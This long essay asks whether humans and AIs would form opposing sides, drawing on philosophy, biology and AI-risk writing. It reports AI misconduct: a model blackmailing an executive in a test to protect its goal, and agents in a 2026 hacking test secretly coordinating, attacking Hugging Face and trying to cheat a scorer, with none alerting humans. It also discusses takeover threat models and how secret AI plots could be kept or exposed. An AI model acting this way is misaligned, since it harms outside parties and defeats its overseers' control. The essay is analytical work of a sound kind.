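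Developers will never anticipate every situation, so a model's fallback behaviour matters even if post-training determines what it does most of the time. The AI Futures Project has a good answer to this argument. It says that anyone who turns on a superintelligent AI and just hopes its training data was good has already failed. It also says that if bad stories can make AIs worse, good ones should make them better, and it half-seriously proposed writing a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. Tice and colleagues have since used about 7.5 million documents of roughly that kind, and got their 9% result.

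### A different character

Anthropic has also written a character for its model to play. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Askell and colleagues write that Claude "is not the robotic AI of science fiction" and need not see itself through any earlier idea of AI. They add that Claude may be humanlike in many ways, because it emerged mainly from a record of human experience, but that it isn't a human.

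Anthropic keeps a version of the distinction in kind between humans and AIs but drops most of the assumptions that usually accompany it. It hopes for a future in which AI systems and humans "can thrive together". It lists a takeover by AIs and a takeover by a group of humans, which could include its own employees, among the worst catastrophes. Its model Claude is not supposed to help other AIs, or other copies of itself, escape human oversight. An AI that behaved this way would side with some humans and AIs against others, depending on what they were trying to do.

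Describing a character doesn't guarantee that a model will have it, and the company admits that its attempt may fail. It also admits that a commercial incentive could affect the traits it encourages, and a friendly AI is easier to sell than a threatening one. Still, if descriptions of AIs influence how models behave, the company's description is one of the few written with that in mind.

Like Čapek's robots, who learned to kill from human history, language models learn from people. Whatever ideas about AI a language model has come mostly from people who were writing about their own fears of slaves, rivals and weapons. This counts against a clean difference in kind between humans and AI, because a machine alien to everything human would not have learned that it was supposed to revolt. How humanlike the training makes a model is a further question.

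Yet training on these stories could also produce the opposition they describe. Children in a feuding family learn whom to hate from their parents' stories, and the feud is still real. If models came to expect that humans and AIs must fight, the two could form opposing camps even though nothing in their natures requires it.

The evidence so far doesn't show this happening. The questions in Tice and colleagues' test cover deception, power and self-preservation, but not loyalty to AIs as a group. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model reasons that its "primary goal of serving American interests" will suffer if Kyle has it wiped, so it decides to blackmail him over his affair. Threatening one man to protect that goal is closer to HAL putting the mission before the crew than to Skynet declaring war on everyone.

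## Are humans and AIs different kinds of agent?

In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith tries to reclassify the human species, and a Microsoft executive has called AI a species. The word suits the humans-versus-AI framing because species differ in kind and nearly every animal clearly belongs to only one. Biologists have more than twenty definitions of a species. Three of the best known are based on breeding, lineage and ecological niche respectively, and they lead to different conclusions about AI.

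### Three definitions of a species

In 1942 the biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations whose members breed with each other, or could, but not with outsiders. Language models don't breed, so on a literal reading they aren't a species. But the definition also fails for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, so it doesn't settle whether language models are a species.

AI models have something that resembles breeding. Engineers can merge two models by averaging their weights, and the merged model sometimes has the skills of both. This normally works only if both started from the same model, because separate training runs store information in different places. Cloud, Le and colleagues found a similar limit in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model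 developed the same preference, though the lists never mentioned owls. This happened only when the two models had the same base model or very similar ones. If this sort of compatibility counts as breeding, AI is a great many species, and chatbots from rival companies almost certainly belong to different ones.

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson preferred to define a species as a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants that evolves separately from others. Models have ancestors in a loose sense, since companies often build a new version from an old one. But the lines don't stay separate, because developers also train models on text that other models wrote, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the web contains so much of it. Some mixing wouldn't rule out calling them species, since bacteria also swap genes across species. A bigger problem is that language models learn mostly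 from human writing. If training on someone's output counts as descent, humans are ancestors of every language model, and its lineage isn't separate from ours. If it doesn't count, models that rival companies trained from scratch are unrelated, so there is no single AI lineage.

In 1976 the biologist Leigh Van Valen defined a species by its niche, which is roughly how it gets what it needs to survive. AI systems depend on electricity, chips and customers, and a model stops running when nobody pays to run it. Wheat depends on people in a similar way, and covers an enormous area because they find it worth planting. But a translation program and a human translator compete for the same jobs, which makes it hard to say that AI has a niche of its own. This definition comes closest to what worries people, because living things often compete hardest when they need the same resources, even without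 hostility.

### Suleyman's "digital species"

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, spread the phrase "digital species" in a TED talk in April 2024. Quartz reported that he thought the word "tools" no longer captured what AI could do, and that a better analogy would help people keep control of it. He also told the audience "don't take this too literally", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft Executive Says AI Is a "New Kind of Digital Species"* (2024), and predicted that people would come to see AIs as companions. Microsoft AI's page about the talk, *What is AI anyway?*, calls the species a metaphor. The technology writer Chris McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, thought the framing was probably premature.

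Suleyman has since used the metaphor as a warning. In August 2025 he wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that companies must build AI for people and "not to be a digital person". In September 2026 he told the BBC that unchecked development could produce a "silicon species" capable of rivalling humans (Euronews, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*, 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'*, he feared that AI systems that set their own objectives, earned money and owned assets would compete with humans for resources, even if they claimed to value humanity.

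This is close to the niche definition, and it makes the word more than just a metaphor. Suppose an AI system could earn money and use it to rent computers. Copies that spent their earnings on more copies would soon outnumber those that didn't, even if nobody had designed them to multiply. That would be natural selection, which doesn't require the copies to have feelings. Suleyman can therefore say without contradiction that AIs don't feel or suffer and have no innate preferences, and also that they might crowd people out, as ivy can crowd out everything else in a garden. But he is describing something that companies might build, and the chatbots they sell today still depend on customers.

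Suleyman was arguing with Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude discusses the model's identity and wellbeing. According to Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's AI consciousness training could have 'disastrous' impact*, he calls this circular reasoning, because a model will repeat the ideas a company puts into its training. "There is no neutral self-expression of what an AI system is," he writes. He is right, but the point applies equally to the AI he would prefer, which never claims to have experiences, because training a model to deny an inner life makes its statements no more reliable than training it to wonder about one. Nobody can settle how different AIs are from people by asking them, and Microsoft and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the question.

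### The case for a difference in kind

Suleyman also argues in his essay that language models differ from humans and other animals because they lack homeostasis, the process by which animals keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within the narrow limits they need to survive. Homeostasis is the reason animals feel hunger and thirst, and probably much of their fear. A model's weights can sit on a disk for a year and remain unchanged. An AI may still have reasons to avoid being switched off, as Skynet did, but they would come from its goals, not from a body.

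A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. Every human pilot has to learn to fly, but what one model has learned is available to ten thousand instances as soon as they are loaded. An operator can also copy a conversation halfway through and continue it in two directions, with both instances remembering the same beginning. Much of human law assumes that agents can't be copied. A court can jail a robber because there is only one of him, and he fears prison because he would lose part of his only life. It isn't obvious what a court should do if one of 3,000 identical instances committed a crime, or whether the threat of deletion would deter an agent that has a backup.

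A third argument is that AIs' internal workings are unfamiliar. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in *Nexus* (2024) that people should read "AI" as "alien intelligence", because these systems reach decisions in ways humans wouldn't. One of his examples is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought it was a mistake, yet AlphaGo won the game. But human players studied AlphaGo's moves and learned from them, so an unfamiliar way of thinking can become more familiar.

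Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, make a more worrying version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say developers grow an AI rather than craft it. Training rewards behaviour that many different sets of aims could produce, so a model may end up with bizarre aims. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy.

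The comparison is good, but humans are the creatures with bizarre aims in it. It shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a desire for another, which would be dangerous in a powerful AI. It doesn't show that humans and AIs differ in kind, since such a process produced both.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found both strange and familiar processes inside a Claude model. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. People are also bad at explaining how they reached an answer. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had candidates for the final word before it began the second line, as many human poets do.

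The argument that AIs work in unfamiliar ways is the weakest of the three, because unfamiliarity is a matter of degree and researchers keep learning more. AIs' lack of a body is a real difference, though engineers could partly change it by putting models in robots. The third difference, that an AI can be copied and a person can't, looks permanent as long as AIs are software.

### AI as part of a human mind

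In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked where a mind stops. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook where he writes down what he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. In their view, if the notebook does the job of a memory, it is part of Otto's mind. Samuel Butler had said something similar when he called machines human limbs.

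*Enacting Media*, a paper on media and cognition, lists reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility among the conditions a tool must meet to count as part of a person's mind. Clark expects AI to meet them. In an interview quoted by the education researcher Stephen Downes (2025), he says we will "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." In a 2025 article, "Extending Minds with Generative AI", Clark argues that humans have always been hybrid thinkers and that the new skill is knowing when to trust the non-biological part. If he is right, one person's mind can have both human and AI parts, so the two can't be neatly divided into separate camps.

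Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best-known critics of the idea, think it rests on a fallacy. They argue that Otto's notebook can affect his thinking without being part of it. They joked that on Clark's view a pencil could believe that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. Some philosophers accept that tools shape and support thought but deny that the tools are literally parts of a mind, a view that *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition.

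This dispute matters less than it seems to for the humans-versus-AI framing, because the notebook isn't Otto's enemy even if it merely supports him. A worse problem is that AI can act against the person using it. Suppose Otto's notebook could rewrite itself overnight, and a rival museum had paid the manufacturer to change the address. Otto would still trust the notebook completely and walk to the wrong building, but it would be odd to say that he had changed his own mind.

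Something can work against a person and still be part of their mind, as an addict's brain does. But an addict's brain belongs only to the addict, whereas a chatbot is controlled by the company that trains it, serves millions of other people and would keep running if Otto died. It also gives him things he never wrote down. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), a paper on drawing and writing with AI, coins the word "midtended" for what lies between a person's own intention and a mere extension of it, and counts an imbalance of power among the risks. Clark himself is concerned, New Scientist reports, that people who depend on online services to extend their minds become vulnerable if those services fail.

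Clark has written that a person's body and brain remain "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, which quotes him, proposes the reverse case, in which a machine is at the centre and humans extend its thinking. People briefly do this work when they solve a CAPTCHA by clicking on the squares with traffic lights. Humans and machines can therefore each be part of what the other does, with no guarantee that they will benefit from it.

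### AI as a cultural technology

According to the extended-mind argument, AI belongs to one person and so is not a separate agent. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) say in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it belongs to everybody. They put large models in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know.

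Farrell and colleagues' clearest comparison is between a language model and a market price. The price of wheat sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know. It leaves out nearly all the detail, yet a baker can act on it. A language model sums up text in a similar way. When people ask a chatbot for help with a job application, they are really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think people see an agent in the chatbot because humans find large systems hard to think about and prefer characters. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

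They also criticise the humans-versus-AI framing directly, complaining that commentators in the technology industry reduce political questions to "a simple battle between machines and humans". They focus instead on a conflict between two groups of people, those who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, for example, but each wants the other to cost less. Because a few companies own the large models, those companies can keep more of the gains.

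This is the most useful of the arguments against difference, but one of its claims is now out of date. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. That comparison doesn't fit OpenAI's agents, which broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Farrell and colleagues did allow that other systems might become agents one day, and they denied only that building bigger language models would produce agents. Besides making the models bigger, developers have given them tools and trained them to complete long tasks.

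In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi again call it a "category error" to believe that large models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents. Whether they are right depends largely on what "self-motivated" means, since an AI that breaks into a company to complete a task is still pursuing a goal, no matter who set the task.

Cosma Shalizi (2025) described language models as less like minds than like a new form of information retrieval. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), by the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, offers a little evidence against this view. When Shanahan searched Google for the more striking phrases from his conversations with chatbots, he found no matches for many of them. A failed search is only weak evidence that a phrase is new, however, and a model that can coin phrases does not necessarily want anything.

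The better reply is that a cultural technology can also be an agent. Companies and armies are social technologies, made of people and rules, and they pursue goals. An AI could also be both, and it would then differ from a human roughly as a company does. Companies and people are not two species at war, but a company can still harm people, for example by poisoning a river.

### AI as humanity's descendants

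Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted that machines would be separate from people but considered them family. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argues that humans pass on both a genetic inheritance and a cultural one, made up of language, skills and knowledge, and that the cultural one now matters more. He therefore regards machines that take over this cultural inheritance as our offspring, even though they would have none of our genes. If they eventually replaced us, they would be succeeding us as children have always succeeded their parents.

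Language models fit this description better than any robot of the 1980s did, because their training starts with human writing. This is also a serious answer to Harari, since an intelligence that learned language from us is not alien in the usual sense.

The comparison of AIs to children is less reassuring than Moravec finds it. Children mostly replace their parents by outliving them, but AIs could arrive in their thousands, already fully capable, while humans still need the same resources. Kinship doesn't prevent violence either. Mehmed III had nineteen brothers strangled when he became Ottoman sultan in 1595. Descendants can also inherit a culture's records without its values. The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues showed that what a model learns from human writing depends partly on which writing its developers select.

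A descendant can differ in kind from its ancestors. Birds are descended from dinosaurs, but a wren is a very different animal from a *Tyrannosaurus*. Moravec gives a good reason to stop calling AI alien, but no reason to think that humans and AIs are one kind of agent, or that people living today should be content to be succeeded.

### Cyborgs and mergers

Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued in "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) that the boundary between organisms and machines had already broken down, as had the one between humans and animals. She thought people lived so closely with machines that it was no longer clear which had made the other. She was writing for socialist feminists, who were arguing over whom the category "women" included, and she wanted them to form alliances based on affinity rather than a shared natural identity. Applied to AI, her argument would mean that humans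 and AIs should choose sides based on what they care about rather than what they are made of.

Some people with diabetes are already cyborgs, in that they wear a pump whose software measures their blood sugar and determines how much insulin to deliver, even while they sleep. Everyone, including the patients themselves, still considers them human. A few mixed cases don't abolish a distinction, any more than mules abolish the one between horses and donkeys.

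In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a much harder case, in which a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient stays awake and notices nothing. It is difficult to say at which layer the patient stops being human and becomes a machine. No surgeon can do this, so for now Haraway's argument shows only that the boundary could fail. She didn't think mixing humans and machines was innocent, either. She called cyborgs the offspring of militarism and capitalism, and RoboCop, released two years later, is a fair example.

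In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether humans and AI could mix on a much larger scale. They start from the fact that AI increasingly shapes what people see, choose and do. One of their examples, mentioned in heise online's *Research*, is AI's influence on how people choose partners, which could in time affect who has children with whom. They suggest that such dependence might eventually join humans and AI in a single unit on which natural selection acts.

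Their model is the origin of complex cells. Roughly two billion years ago, one microbe took in another, and the two came to depend on each other. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that supply energy in nearly every human cell. They have lost most of their genes, can no longer live alone, and reproduce only inside the cells that contain them, so nobody now thinks of them as a separate side.

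According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey has since argued that a lineage can also produce a component from within itself and later absorb it into a larger individual. The component needn't begin as an independent creature, so this route would suit AI, which people made. Rainey adds that observers can easily dismiss such a component as a tool.

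He also sets a strict test. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination. Today's combinations fail this test because children don't inherit a parent's chatbot, and the company that runs it may replace it for everyone at once. Whole societies are a better candidate. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologist Deric Bownds takes the article to suggest that competition between cultures could turn into competition between hybrids of cultures and AI. If that happened, every side would again include both humans and AIs.

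A merger would end the division between humans and AI, but it wouldn't necessarily be good for humans. According to a statement on the research from idw, a German science news service, many of the great transitions in evolution involved a loss of autonomy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that became part of larger cells, and humans could lose their independence in a similar way.

### Counting the AIs

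Whether a being clearly belongs to a camp depends on what counts as one being. An invented company makes the difficulty easier to see. It has one set of weights, which at noon on a Tuesday is running as 100,000 instances, each busy with one conversation. (Real systems are messier, since one loaded copy of a model can handle many conversations at once.) The company has written three characters for the model to play:

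- Ada, a general assistant, accounts for 60,000 instances, each helping one user.
- Rook, a negotiator, accounts for 30,000. Half of them represent tenants and half represent those tenants' landlords, in 15,000 disputes over rent.
- Vera, an auditor, accounts for 10,000, which check the work of Ada and Rook for the company.

The company also stores two million conversations that users can resume whenever they like.

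David Chalmers, who helped to invent Otto, has recently asked which of these things a person is talking to. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The "quasi" lets him describe what the thing does without claiming that it has a real mind. He thinks it is a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation and its memory, rather than the model or a particular piece of hardware.

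A user's first message may go to a computer in Virginia and the second to one in Oregon, though the user seems to be talking to the same partner throughout. Chalmers compares this partner to the basket on a shopping website, which is the same basket whichever server stores it. On his view, the company has two million quasi-agents, most of them idle.

The thread is an imperfect unit. If a tenant edits an earlier message, the conversation splits in two, and both branches are equally good candidates for the Rook she began with. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Ben Congdon (2025) objects that Chalmers focuses on mechanics and largely omits phenomenology, or how the conversation partner appears in experience. A tenant who has dealt with Rook for a month may feel that she knows Rook, rather than a particular thread.

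Characters are also hard to count because, as Shanahan points out, a model can play a whole distribution of them at the same time. His example is the game Twenty Questions. A model that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one, and if the player asks for the final answer again, it can name a different object that fits all the same clues. Until it answers, such a model is playing a range of possible characters, each with a different object in mind.

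The ways of counting give these results:

| What counts as one AI | Number | Whom it works for |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 | Tenants, landlords, other users and the company, all at once |
| An instance | 100,000 | One client now, perhaps that client's opponent a minute later |
| A character | 3 | Rook works for both sides of every dispute, and Vera checks on Rook |
| A conversation thread | 2,000,000 | Usually one client, for as long as the thread lasts |
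| A part of its user's mind | No separate agents | The user, if it is loyal |
| A part of a cultural technology | No separate agents | Whoever owns it or knows how to use it |

The correct row depends on the purpose of the count, just as a librarian might count 40,000 titles or 90,000 books in the same library. An engineer looking for a hidden flaw should count sets of weights, because every instance with the same weights has the same flaw. Someone who wants to know which Rook promised her a lower rent should count threads.

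The last column doesn't fit clear membership well. Agents are easy to sort by what they are made of, since the tenant is human and her Rook is software. But if camps depend on whom an agent acts for, the tenant and her Rook are on one side, and the landlord and his are on the other. The two ways of sorting give the same camps in the first Terminator film but different ones in the rent dispute, where a tenant can't tell which side the other negotiator is on just from learning that it is an AI.

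She can't be sure of her own Rook either. Even while working for her, it may favour landlords because the company makes more money from them or because of some quirk in its training. To find out, she would need to see Rook's instructions, know who pays the company, and compare the advice it gives her with the advice it gives her landlord.

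## Would AIs act as one side against humans?

In the invented rent dispute, 15,000 copies of Rook argue for tenants and 15,000 more argue for their landlords. To stage an uprising, they would all have to drop their clients and work for each other. They would need to act as one side (unity) and have some reason to act against people (opposition). Writers on AI risk mostly argue that AIs would have such a reason, but their favourite comparison, with a more intelligent species, makes it easy to assume unity as well.

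### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls his version of the comparison the gorilla problem. *Stuart Russell*, You On AI's short guide to his work, explains that the ancestors of humans and gorillas split about ten million years ago, and one branch became more intelligent. What happens to gorillas now depends on humans. If people build machines much more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the gorillas' position. According to a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in The Next Web, humans probably couldn't keep their "supremacy and autonomy" beside such machines unless the problem got more attention.

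The gorillas' history doesn't fit the humans-versus-AI framing well. Since the 1990s, war and mining in eastern Congo have helped cut the number of Grauer's gorillas by more than half. The militias were fighting each other, the miners wanted minerals, and park rangers died trying to protect the animals. Humans decided what happened to the gorillas without acting as one side, and mostly without wishing them any harm. If AI did to people what people have done to gorillas, it would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't much resemble the war between humans and machines in *The Terminator*.

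Russell doesn't expect hatred either. In a newspaper piece reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he sets aside Hollywood's robot that "decides to hate humans" and worries instead about a machine pursuing a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about. He defends this view against several critics in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). The psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that AIs won't have destructive emotions unless people build them in. Russell replies, much as in the argument about Skynet and the plug, that a machine will try to survive and gather resources anyway to achieve its objective.

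The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand that it was causing problems. Russell answers that it might understand this and carry on anyway, because those problems don't count against its objective. Tobacco executives, similarly, kept selling cigarettes even though they could read the medical research on the harm.

On this account, the conflict comes from how people build the machine, so they might avoid it by building the machine differently. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. He counts corporations as agents, alongside humans and robots, and his argument applies to any powerful agent with the wrong objective, whether or not it belongs to a species. The argument fits language models less well than programs with a written objective, because nobody can look up a trained model's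 objective, which makes a wrong one harder to find.

### The second species argument

In 2014 *The Economist* ended a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* by saying that the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to the premise that advanced AIs would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He likes it as a way to prompt intuitions but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

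The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, tried to fill in the logic. He warns that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species", and keeps the word in quotation marks. With the reasons he gives in his conclusion, the argument has four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will pursue large-scale goals on their own, because training often rewards goal-directed behaviour and the goals sometimes grow in scope.
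3. The goals will conflict with ours, because human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future through their intelligence, technology and coordination.

None of these premises requires a separate species. The East India Company, for example, was no more intelligent than its rivals, but it roughly satisfied the other three. London merchants founded it in 1600 to make money from trade. Two centuries later it governed much of India, where its shareholders' interest in revenue conflicted with the interests of the people it taxed. This didn't require hatred of Indians, and most of the Company's soldiers were Indian.

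Only the fourth premise involves AIs acting together, and even there Ngo doesn't require all of them to do so. A single AI might seize control after a technological breakthrough. Or several misaligned AIs might gain influence until they outweigh both humans and the AIs still loyal to them, in which case some AIs would lose alongside humans. The outcome would also depend on how well humans cooperate politically and economically, so Ngo doesn't assume that humanity is united either.

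Of the premises, the second relies most on an unsupported comparison with a species. Evolution gave every species a drive to survive and reproduce, and Ngo points out that humans owe their success to this drive as well as to their intelligence. An AI would have to get something similar from its training. In 2020 he trusted this premise least, assuming the first was true, and he admitted that his arguments about goals might treat AIs too much like people. By 2026 AI agents were working for days on projects that nobody had given them, which is some evidence for the premise, though the projects in the best-documented case were still about passing a test.

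Ngo also borrows a comparison from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People should prepare even if they doubt the message and don't know whether the aliens are hostile. That advice is sensible, but the aliens would presumably arrive together from one planet, while AIs come from rival companies.

### Hanson and Carlsmith on othering

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that much of this fear is prejudice. In a passage quoted by Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Hanson says that talk of strange and powerful AIs sets off a "fear-of-difference heuristic", and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong terms for the attitude. Carlsmith reconstructs the charge roughly like this:

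1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone, seize power or make the future worthless.
2. AIs are not more likely to do any of these things.
3. So the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

Hanson has two reasons for the second step. He expects AIs to take over jobs and social roles designed for humans, under the same laws and incentives, so their values shouldn't be very alien. He also thinks future humans will be stranger than we assume. Human values have changed enormously, which he attributes mostly to competition and technology rather than better reasoning, and they will keep changing even without AI.

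Carlsmith agrees that the risk of prejudice is real, but he thinks some differences justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you may reasonably worry when Bob gains power. Carlsmith adds that ethics depends on drawing distinctions, such as the one that makes it fine to own a laptop but not a slave. He also notes that people such as Yudkowsky don't object to minds made of silicon and are generally willing to care about an AI's welfare.

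His main objection is that Hanson too quickly infers that AIs that fit into the human economy would share human values. AIs could fit in and still harm humans, as a cuckoo chick fits into a reed warbler's nest and pushes out the warbler's eggs. It is also unclear whether laws protecting people would still work if AIs held most of the physical power needed to enforce them.

Carlsmith finds the point about future humans harder to answer. Suppose that in ten generations people will have values that would horrify us even after careful reflection. If this is a good reason to control the values of AIs, it seems an equally good reason to control those of our descendants, which sounds tyrannical. Carlsmith tests this on the ancient Greeks. Aristotle defended slavery, but if better arguments would have changed his mind, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson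 can't use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change. Carlsmith leaves the problem open and says that people who work on AI should feel uncomfortable about it.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as evidence. We have evidence about Bob, but nobody can examine an AI that doesn't exist yet, so people can only study today's models and the training that produces them. Hanson's charge of othering fits someone who fears every AI because it runs on chips or because of a film, but not someone who fears a particular model because it blackmailed an executive in a test. That second person may start othering, though, if they then say that AIs in general are like this.

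### Barnett's clever people

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett says Carlsmith missed Hanson's further claim that AIs would not form a natural coalition against humans. Clever people could presumably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't try, because they have different interests and little "class consciousness". Barnett expects future struggles for power to divide people and AIs along lines other than human versus AI.

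He concludes that writers of AI takeover stories shouldn't treat many AIs, or even many copies of one model, as a single character. He criticises a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for using the name Alex for both one copy and all the copies together. In his view, a violent plot would also be hard to organise, because any AI that heard about it might disagree and expose it. He also sees no obvious reason for an AI trained to catch other AIs deceiving people to change sides, since it needn't see itself as "an AI" fighting "the humans".

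Barnett's comparison is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone puts AIs on the same side, but it is weaker for copies of the same model. Two clever people have different parents, memories and bank accounts, while two instances of a model start with the same weights and may differ only in what they have read since.

Another commenter, Nick K., replied that Barnett was assuming there would be many AIs that reliably serve people. Without those, he thought, the result could look "functionally the same" for humans even if the AIs never formed a coalition. In North America, for example, Britain and France fought each other repeatedly while Indigenous peoples lost land to both. But the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, bargained with both empires for decades, and their position got much worse after France lost its territory there in 1763. Divided AIs might leave people similar room to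 bargain, as long as the AIs stayed divided and people had something to offer.

AIs might also fail together without any agreement. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers why many systems might fail simultaneously. Ordinary software already can. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines that relied on them had to cancel flights. Misaligned AIs with the same flaw could likewise all misbehave when the same opportunity arose.

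### How hard is it to keep a plot secret?

An example with invented numbers shows how much Barnett's point about exposure depends on whether the plotters are alike. Suppose each plotter has a 1% chance of reporting the plot to humans. If *n* plotters decide independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls as *n* grows. If they are copies that always make the same decision, either all of them report it or none does, so the chance stays at 0.99 however many there are.

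| Number of plotters | Chance of secrecy if they decide independently | Chance of secrecy if they all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 700 | Under 0.1% | 99% |

So Barnett is right about a plot among 700 different AIs, but his argument offers almost no reassurance about 700 perfect copies. Most real cases would fall in between. Copies of a model don't always decide alike, since they have different tasks and their answers usually involve some randomness. If the 700 were ten groups of 70, with only the members of each group deciding alike, the plot would stay secret 90% of the time, as it would with ten independent plotters.

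The similarity between copies of an AI would also help people trying to prevent a plot. If every copy makes the same decision, developers need to test only one to learn what the others would do. This works only if that copy can't tell it is being tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of their hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for each other, and many of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was the incident behind "Skynet Day". OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, give these figures:

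| What the investigators counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents that took part on the message board | About 1,200 |
| Messages and files they sent | More than 70,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Share that joined, among the 533 agents already established on the board | Over 90% |
| Agents that considered alerting a human | Between 3 and 6 |
| Agents that did so | 0 |

Barnett had criticised Cotra's story about Alex. Cotra was one of the investigators, and much of what they found looks more like her picture than his. The agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and those close to the end of their runs passed on their notes. One agent organised much of the early work, at times sending about a tenth of all the assignments. Some agreed to risky experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help the rest. When one hesitated, another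 urged it to go ahead, saying the information would save "hundreds". The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that this selflessness makes the agents "a scary foe". He also quotes Cotra, who found the incident far more severe than she had expected.

The selflessness was real, but many of the volunteers gave up little because they had little time left or believed they had already failed the test. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments called off its own version minutes before finishing, because the experiment might have kept it from passing. The investigators also had AI analysts classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysts tagged 97 as interested in the test's scoring program and only 21 as wanting to help other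 agents or the group.

The agents also quarrelled. One suspected that somebody reckless or malicious had overwritten its work. Another announced a risky plan and gave the others about forty seconds to veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had written them. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

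The agents were mostly looking for information from Hugging Face about how OpenAI would mark their test. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, so they were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out the answers but thought the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could apparently have submitted the answers and passed.

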